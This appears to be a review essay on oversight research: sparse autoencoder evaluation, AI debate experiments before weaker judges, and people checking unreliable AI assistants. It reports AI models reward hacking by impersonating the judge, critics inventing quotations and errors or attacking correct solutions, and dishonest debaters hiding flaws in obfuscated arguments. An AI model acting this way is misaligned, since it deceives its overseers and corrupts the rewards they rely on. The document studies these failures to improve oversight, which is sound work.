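Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions "match" normal SAEs. No single version did best on every test. The one that scored 0.69 at detecting concepts scored only about 0.55 at editing facts. In the paper's own significance tests, which also covered a second layer and a second model, normal SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

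The soft-frozen version, which had the best editing score, was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of about 0.6 to something the SAE has learned that is unrelated to the starting point. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning, lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64. Those scores are lower than a normal SAE's, but still surprisingly good for features that stay so close to random.

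The control therefore weakens the evidence for SAEs without eliminating it. Before 2026, a researcher could have taken an interpretability score of 0.90 as a sign that her SAE had found real concepts. Now she would have to compare it with a restricted SAE's score, and only the difference would count as evidence that it had. Korznikov and colleagues recommend this comparison for new designs. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

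### Discovery, and the limits of the negative results

The best case for SAEs is that they can suggest things nobody thought to look for, as the question-mark feature did, whereas a linear probe can find only what someone has labelled in advance. Nanda and Marks both saw value in this, and Smith and colleagues were especially interested in using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures in models. Whether the features are the model's true concepts matters less for this purpose, because researchers can check each suggestion by other means.

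However, SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Marks and his colleagues used SAEs in an auditing exercise, in which researchers tried to work out what was wrong with a model, but he later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning did well at the same task. A participant in his exchange with Nanda said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that are easier to set up or that don't require access to a model's internals.

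In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the wider field and recommends judging it claim by claim instead of dismissing whole areas. But he says he still had no success story to offer for AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

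The negative results have sometimes been overread too. Korznikov and colleagues begin by saying that failures on practical tasks cast doubt on whether SAEs find meaningful features. Marks had already disputed that inference, and the DeepMind team had listed several other explanations for its result. The DeepMind experiment shows that the SAEs it tested were worse at one important task than an alternative that takes little compute. The experiment leaves open whether better SAEs would close the gap, and Smith and colleagues said they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

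The team didn't need to settle that before moving on, because it only had to judge that its time was better spent elsewhere. The original investment was also a reasonable bet, since a low chance of an enormous benefit can justify years of work. The summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, describes Nanda's view of this kind of interpretability as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

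Researchers' long delay in comparing SAEs with linear probes is harder to justify. Burns and colleagues had used such probes for comparison in 2022, before either of Anthropic's papers appeared, and the probes take little compute to train. With an earlier comparison, the field could have learned much sooner how much SAEs had to improve, although the result would not have shown that SAEs were a bad idea.

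## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

Debate is a way to supervise a model through what it writes, even when it knows far more than its supervisor. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in short statements, after which a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a system by having it play this zero-sum game against itself, and could then ask it questions without holding more debates.

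The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained for long enough should learn it. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. OpenAI, where they worked, said it hoped that well-trained debaters could produce "value-aligned behavior far beyond the capabilities of the human judge".

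An example from the paper shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a false count of the prime numbers below about a million. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which add up to her total. At least one of these must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She splits that count in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the sums and whether that number is prime.

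Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge can check answers only to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the example likewise requires Bob to know which half of Alice's count is wrong.

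### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its non-blank pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two players could see the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns to reveal three pixels each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 per cent on random pixels and 85.2 per cent after a debate.

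The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. In a version without this rule, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

The players were search programs with full access to the judge, not trained debaters, and they could not misreport pixels. Their advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues explained that they had substituted greater knowledge for better reasoning because AI systems of the time were worse than people at most tasks. They left larger tests to future work and listed reasons why debate might fail, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear. The paper therefore doesn't overstate what its experiment showed, but many later tests made the same substitution.

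### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. Christiano had co-written the original proposal. The team found several tricks that helped dishonest debaters, and changed the rules to block those tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the team let opponents question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made.

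They could not fix one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither knew which step was at fault. Their simplified example was RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows is not prime but whose factors nobody had found. A liar who says it has no prime factors can argue that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without finding a factor, whereas Bob could always point to the wrong half of Alice's count.

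A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is. It can assert a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then repeat the process. If the argument has 60 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 60 chance of finding the flaw.

Judges cannot distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. One honest argument had reached about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. If the steps of a 30-step argument are independent and all must hold, a judge who is 99 per cent confident in each step should be 74 per cent confident in the whole. At 96 per cent per step, confidence in the whole falls to 29 per cent. A layperson judging the argument would have to distinguish 99 from 96 per cent confidence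 in each step, which is difficult.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything for which there is an argument humans can understand, however long. They wrote, "We now believe this hope was overly optimistic." They were less sure that the tactic mattered in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters had many other tricks.

In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakens this requirement with rules under which an honest debater can win using a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

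In 2025 the same three theorists addressed obfuscated arguments with a new format, prover-estimator debate. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, the problem is that a dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. In the new format, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second debater does not have to find the flaw. The format's guarantee requires honest arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimated probabilities must not change the conclusion. The 30-step argument above fails this condition. The mathematics impressed Barnes, but she did not think it solved the examples from her own experiments.

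### When the judge cannot see the text

Many later tests used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to each question and picked quotations to support them. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. The quotations made the judges more accurate but the arguments did not, and the judges did best with the quotations alone.

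The researchers thought the debaters might need to answer each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) they added counter-arguments. They also gave judges up to five minutes and kept only the 16 who had done best in a trial run. Judges could decline to answer. When they had only a mild incentive to decline, they gave the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments, 72.8 per cent with them and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The team had warned that the first study was not strong evidence against debate in general, and they limited their conclusion from the second to reading comprehension.

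Debate did better when the judge could see only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge is not told when. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not have the same benefit.

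In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems helped judges answer questions about a story. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent. Accuracy also rose as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to defend.

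However, consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in some earlier work had believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If a judge does this whether or not the consultant is right, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent, so debate only has to do better than chance. Michael's group later trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate. They found no significant gain of this kind with the other methods they tested.

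Debaters who can read a story that the judge can't see have an advantage that may not exist in other tasks. If one debater misdescribes a scene, the other can quote the passage that contradicts the description, and the judge only needs to read it. But when a judge has all of a difficult proof and can't follow it, the debaters have no new evidence to show and have to help the judge reason. Experiments with hidden text therefore don't show whether debate helps a judge who has the evidence but can't evaluate it. That case is more important if people are to supervise systems that think better than they do.

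Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than on the hidden stories, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Eleven losses in sixteen comparisons

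In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako published a larger test in which the judge could see everything. They used programming tasks and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-5-mini debated before the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B. The debaters wrote their own solutions, whereas most earlier studies had assigned each debater an answer to defend. The judge could decide that both solutions were right or both wrong.

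The judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one, by 5.1 percentage points. The conditions varied the task, the models, whether there were one or two proposed solutions, and whether each debater gave its first speech or the best of four.

They also included an answers-only control, in which the judge saw the proposed solutions but none of the speeches. In nearly every condition, its verdicts were as good as or better than they were with the debate. The judge benefited from seeing a stronger model's solution but not from hearing the models argue about it. This resembles the first QuALITY study, in which the quotations helped but the arguments did not.

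The speeches seem to have made the judge too willing to accept wrong solutions. On programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge accepted 30 per cent of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39 per cent after consultancy and 90 per cent after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was right 62 per cent of the time after consultancy and 11 per cent after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two debaters confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

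Both solutions were right in 82 per cent of these programming rounds, so these extreme figures come from a minority of cases. Those cases still matter because a supervisor is most useful when the system is wrong.

Some of the results favoured debate. On the harder ARC-AGI puzzles with one GPT-5-mini solution, choosing the best of four speeches raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent. Selecting speeches this way crudely imitates training, which would also favour more successful speeches. Elasky and Nakasako said the idea that training would help was speculative. On programming tasks with one solution, the same selection slightly favoured consultancy.

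### A different format and stronger models

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported large gains. It replaced the two-solution format with one in which a model, the proposer, wrote a solution and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. It also used stronger models and mostly harder tasks, and changed the main measure from accuracy to macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

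Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points of macro-F1 in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In June the team added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. The macro-F1 scores for all eight pairings are below. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any speeches.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
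|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
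| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The first three rows are good evidence that debate can help a judge who sees everything, because debate also beat the answer-only control by at least 0.15. The gains on mathematics look weaker when compared with that control. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 0.064, but only because the consultant's speeches made the judge do worse. The judge did just as well with no speeches as with debate. For the weakest pair, the judge did worse with debate than with the answer alone.

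Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that separated the successes from the failures among their first five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. On programming tasks, the gpt-oss judge mostly summarised the critic's objections. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, this judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The researchers call the first condition a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule and they could not separate it from the models' general ability.

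The size of debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on the prompt for the larger Qwen pair on programming tasks. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance after consultancy and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which was still statistically significant.

In the successful pairings, further rounds of argument rarely changed the judge's verdict. It was the same 94 to 99 per cent of the time whether the judge saw the full exchange or only the critic's first speech. In the original theory, debate works because the debaters' replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, as in the prime number example. These gains must have come from something else, so they are not evidence for the theory.

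### Was it a debate?

One reader objected that this sounded closer to a grader with assistance than to adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nothing rewarded it for misleading the judge. The researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with a consultant that believes its own answer, and planned to test adversarial debate as well.

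The objection limits what the gains show, because in the successful pairings the judge's scores came within three points of the critic's own. If the critic was trustworthy, a developer could have got much the same verdicts by asking it directly, but people want debate for cases in which they can't assume the critic is trustworthy. The judges in these pairings usually did some checking of their own, but the researchers later wrote that judges were probably often rubber-stamping the critic's view. The larger Qwen judge did much worse when its critic was wrong, though those questions were probably harder too.

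### Choosing a measure for the judge

The same reader also worried that macro-F1 could favour debate. An F1 score combines two rates. For right solutions, precision is the share of the solutions the judge accepts that really are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions.

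The researchers defended the measure with the example of a judge who always agrees. If the proposer is right 60.8 per cent of the time, this judge is 60.8 per cent accurate without reading anything. For right solutions, its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 1.216 / 1.608, or 0.756. It never identifies a wrong solution, so its other F1 is 0. The average is 0.378, which better reflects how little use the judge is. (The 60.8 per cent comes from the Claude Opus pairing, but the real judge there did not always agree, since it scored 0.615 after consultancy.)

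Macro-F1 also has a weakness, as the reader pointed out. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random. One accepts half of them and the other accepts 90 per cent. Both are 50 per cent accurate, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. Because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the consultant, debate could score higher than consultancy without helping judges tell right solutions from wrong ones.

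The researchers checked how much of their result could be explained by the judge accepting solutions at different rates. For the larger Qwen pair on programming tasks, the judge accepted 79.0 per cent of solutions after debate and 86.4 per cent after consultancy. Random judges with those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point. The real judge's scores differed by 14 points. The researchers also calculated Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random, however often that judge accepts. Debate was significantly better on this measure in all five pairings where it had improved macro-F1.

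This answers the objection about the direction of the gains, but only partly answers the one about their size. In plain accuracy, the five gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points. For the larger Qwen pair on programming tasks, the gain was 7.6 points in accuracy and 14 in macro-F1. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the macro-F1 gain may overestimate how many more verdicts were correct.

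### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, rather than on a text hidden from them. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate the debates and consultancies. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Across all the experiments, 507 people each judged one case.

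Judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. It did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The two groups started about ten points apart, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. People who begin below 50 per cent on a two-way question will tend to move towards 50 if they change their answers at random. Random changes alone would not be expected to take them to 57.6 per cent, but that is still not far above chance.

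Results with AI judges were mixed: debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. The human result is encouraging because Irving and colleagues had human supervisors in mind. But the debaters' advantage was mostly that they knew facts about obscure subjects that the judges did not, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether people can follow reasoning they could not do themselves.

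### Two selections from the same record

Someone who hopes debate works could cite Khan and colleagues, the three large gains of May 2026 and the improvement in Carro and colleagues' human judges. She could discount the February study because its judges were small models, and the QuALITY studies because people wrote the arguments under artificial limits. A sceptic could cite the studies she discounted, along with the mixed results of 2024 and the finding that rebuttals add nothing. He could discount the gains with hidden text because quotations explain them, and the May study because its critic had no reason to lie.

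The findings on both lists are real, and there are good reasons for discounting some of them. A reader could still go wrong by applying those reasons only to unwelcome results, as the would-be parents did when they rated the same research method more highly when it gave the answer they hoped for. A consistent reader who discounts the February study because its judges were weak should also ask whether the stronger judges in May faced a critic that might deceive them.

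Elasky and Nakasako's two studies are hard to combine because so much changed between them. The researchers gave reasons for the changes. For example, they dropped the two-solution format because debaters rewarded only for their own answers would have no incentive to engage with each other, and they abandoned some tasks because the models had nearly mastered them or the answer keys were unreliable. Such changes are normal in research and don't indicate bias, but they leave it unclear whether the format, the models, the tasks or the instructions produced the improvement. This would have been easier to tell if the second study had kept the first one's format and measure as a comparison.

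In the first study, six of the 11 losses came from comparisons with two solutions, and the other five came from the eight comparisons with one solution and a critic. The format with a critic is close to the later one, but it still usually lost with weaker models. Better judges and critics therefore probably account for much of the change.

There is evidence that, at test time, a critic can help a capable judge assess code and logic puzzles if the critic is better than the judge at finding errors and is not trying to deceive. This holds even when the judge can see everything. With weaker judges, debate has often made no difference and has sometimes done harm.

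### What happens when debaters train

The original proposal was about training, but most of these experiments did not train the debaters. Training could improve debate by teaching debaters to find real flaws, or worsen it by teaching them to exploit the judge. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), increased the judge's accuracy, but again on stories the judge could not see.

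Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to exploit the judge, a behaviour called reward hacking, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. After 30 per cent of the training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

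In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

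The result is the best evidence so far for the original proposal, but the game needed careful adjustment. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, and acknowledge that a word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

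The critic's behaviour also counts against a simple version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting. Even when instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because only rejections earned a reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first debater reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Rebuttals had not helped in the May study, where the critic was free to agree, so they may be useful mainly when a debater has learned to mislead.

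Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also used debate to train a model to be more accurate at mathematics, but that their critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. In one version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the final speech, when the other side could no longer reply.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting for more effective critiques brought no clear further gain. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The disagreement is unresolved, because selecting from a fixed set of speeches cannot reproduce everything that happens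 in training, and Arcadia used only 28 questions in its main experiments.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that a system is honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument requires debate to supply trustworthy rewards. It also makes assumptions about whether the system tries enough alternatives during training and settles on a good strategy, and whether dishonest debaters can avoid detection by using obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports the requirement about rewards, but it covered one kind of mathematics problem, with one pair of related models and only a few training runs. It did not test whether a model that had learned to deceive would become honest.

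All these training experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure whether the judge was being fooled. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research or choices between values. A persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose in such tasks than in a calculation, and if the debaters learned to fool the judge, the developers would have no answer key to check against.

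## People answering questions with an unreliable AI assistant

A person can also question a single AI system, without a second system to argue against it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and found that people working with a model did much better than the people or the model did alone. Another team later re-examined the transcripts and argued that people could have gained some of this advantage without noticing that the model was wrong.

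The experiment was a simplified form of "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. Bowman and colleagues used published answer keys instead of experts, and let participants chat with the model but not retrain it.

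One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. The other was QuALITY, the story questions from the debate experiments, with the story on screen and a limit of five minutes. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
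| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |

Only four people contributed to each column. The researchers had hired five for each task but excluded one who scored far higher than the others without help (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 on QuALITY), because the design requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases in which the model failed to help.

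Bowman and colleagues called the results an "encouraging sign" that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models. They described conversation with a model as "an imperfect but surprisingly effective strategy for oversight", though they did not think their results justified relying on it with more capable systems. Participants reported cross-examining the model, for example by asking whether each possible answer was true or false and restarting the chat each time so that the model could not repeat itself.

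Cross-examining the model failed in one case the paper describes. A participant asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was the authoritarian style, but in separate chats the model denied this and favoured a democratic style, and the participant believed it. Cross-examination can expose a model's error only if the model contradicts itself.

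### Scoring well without catching an error

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gain on MMLU, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions with four options each. She guesses the other 57 and gets about 14 right, so she scores about 57. The model also scores 57, and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the 43 she knows and copies the model's answers to the other 57, about 32 or 33 of those will be right. Together they score between 75 and 76, about 18 more than either would alone.

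She has not caught any errors. She never looked at the model's answers to the 43 questions she knew, and she accepted all its answers to the others, including about 24 wrong ones.

The figures in this example are invented to match the separate MMLU scores, and the combined score is close to the participants' 75.4 per cent. This shows that a gain of this size is possible without any checking, but not that the participants followed the rule. Following the rule would raise scores less in practice, because people are not always right about what they know and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard.

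If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability a, then

combined accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − a)

If she knows 43 per cent of the answers (k = 0.43), she adds about 4 points to the accuracy of a model that is 90 per cent accurate and 0.4 points to one that is 99 per cent accurate. The gain is also smaller on harder questions. If she knows only 5 per cent of the answers, she adds half a point to the model that is 90 per cent accurate. On the questions she can't answer, she is exactly as accurate as the model, and those are the questions for which people need scalable oversight.

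Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this rule in the transcripts of 399 attempts at MMLU questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

This is weak evidence, because people would probably ask more about harder questions even if asking helped them. An average of 4.5 messages also suggests that many participants did more than copy an answer. The original experiment can't settle the matter, since participants answered different questions with and without the model, and nobody recorded which answers they already knew. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

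Their criticism also doesn't apply to QuALITY, where the gain was about as large and the number of messages made no difference. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. This is a real check, but it works only when the person has a reliable text to search.

Bowman and colleagues therefore read slightly too much into the MMLU score when they called conversation an effective strategy for oversight. They listed six limitations, but did not mention that people might just be pooling their knowledge with the model's. They could have tested this with a deference baseline, by having participants record their own answer and confidence before seeing the model's answer, then calculating what the deference rule would score on the same questions.

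An even simpler baseline is to copy the model's answer every time. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers instead of an assigned one. Copying then scores as well as the model does, and that score is much harder to beat than the consultancy baseline in many debate experiments. They knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

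### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants were likely to know which was right. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

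The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people's accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversations to 71 per cent after. The model alone scored 75 per cent. People who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, but those who had read them did not improve significantly more. The arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

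People caught some of the model's errors. In 192 cases, a participant faced a question the model had got wrong, and in 72 of these the participant answered correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the chat, and in 40 the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer by probing. The overall score implies that participants also answered wrongly about 100 times when the model had been right, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

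The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final probabilities. The researchers had told them that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

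The lists did not help. People who received them scored 73 per cent and the others 74, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, also scored 73 per cent. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, though the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

After their research, participants in both halves of the main experiment were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

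That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an answer is 75 per cent likely to be right, and a search finds a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence to about 82 per cent, so even a careful person will become more confident in some wrong answers. If she does find a contradiction, she should lower her confidence to about 43 per cent. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall from 75 to about 66 per cent.

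In the experiment it rose, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have counted any support for part of the model's reasoning as support for its answer. The sources they found may also have been misleading, since GPT-4 had got these questions wrong too. A larger group researching the same questions without seeing the model's answer would help separate the two explanations.

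The participants had no obvious reason to want the AI to be right. In the second wave of the experiment they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Expecting the AI to be right therefore seems to explain the rise better than hoping it was. People who oversee AI systems at work may do both. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. She may trust the model because it is usually right about other things, and her institution may also want a favourable answer.

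The null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The experiment was designed to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggested research questions were likely to help, so better suggestions might have worked. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, on questions with two answers and with judges who were mostly not experts. They write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

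### Higher scores and fewer corrections

Confirmation bias can also affect the researchers who run such experiments. Someone who expects assistance to help people oversee a model will find a higher score reassuring, and may not ask whether those people corrected more of the model's errors. Nothing in Bowman and colleagues' paper shows that this happened to them, but their main measure would not have shown whether participants corrected more errors.

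In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions related to AI safety, taking the most common answer from three people for each question. In one form of assistance, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. People's overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent without this assistance and 64.5 per cent with it. On the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 36.2 per cent without assistance and 21.8 per cent with it. The higher overall score came from people agreeing with Gemini more often when it was right. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the changes.

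People and models can still do better together than either does alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an AI system and groups of people separately check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. Using the human verdict whenever the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. On the 280 sentences with such low confidence, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent.

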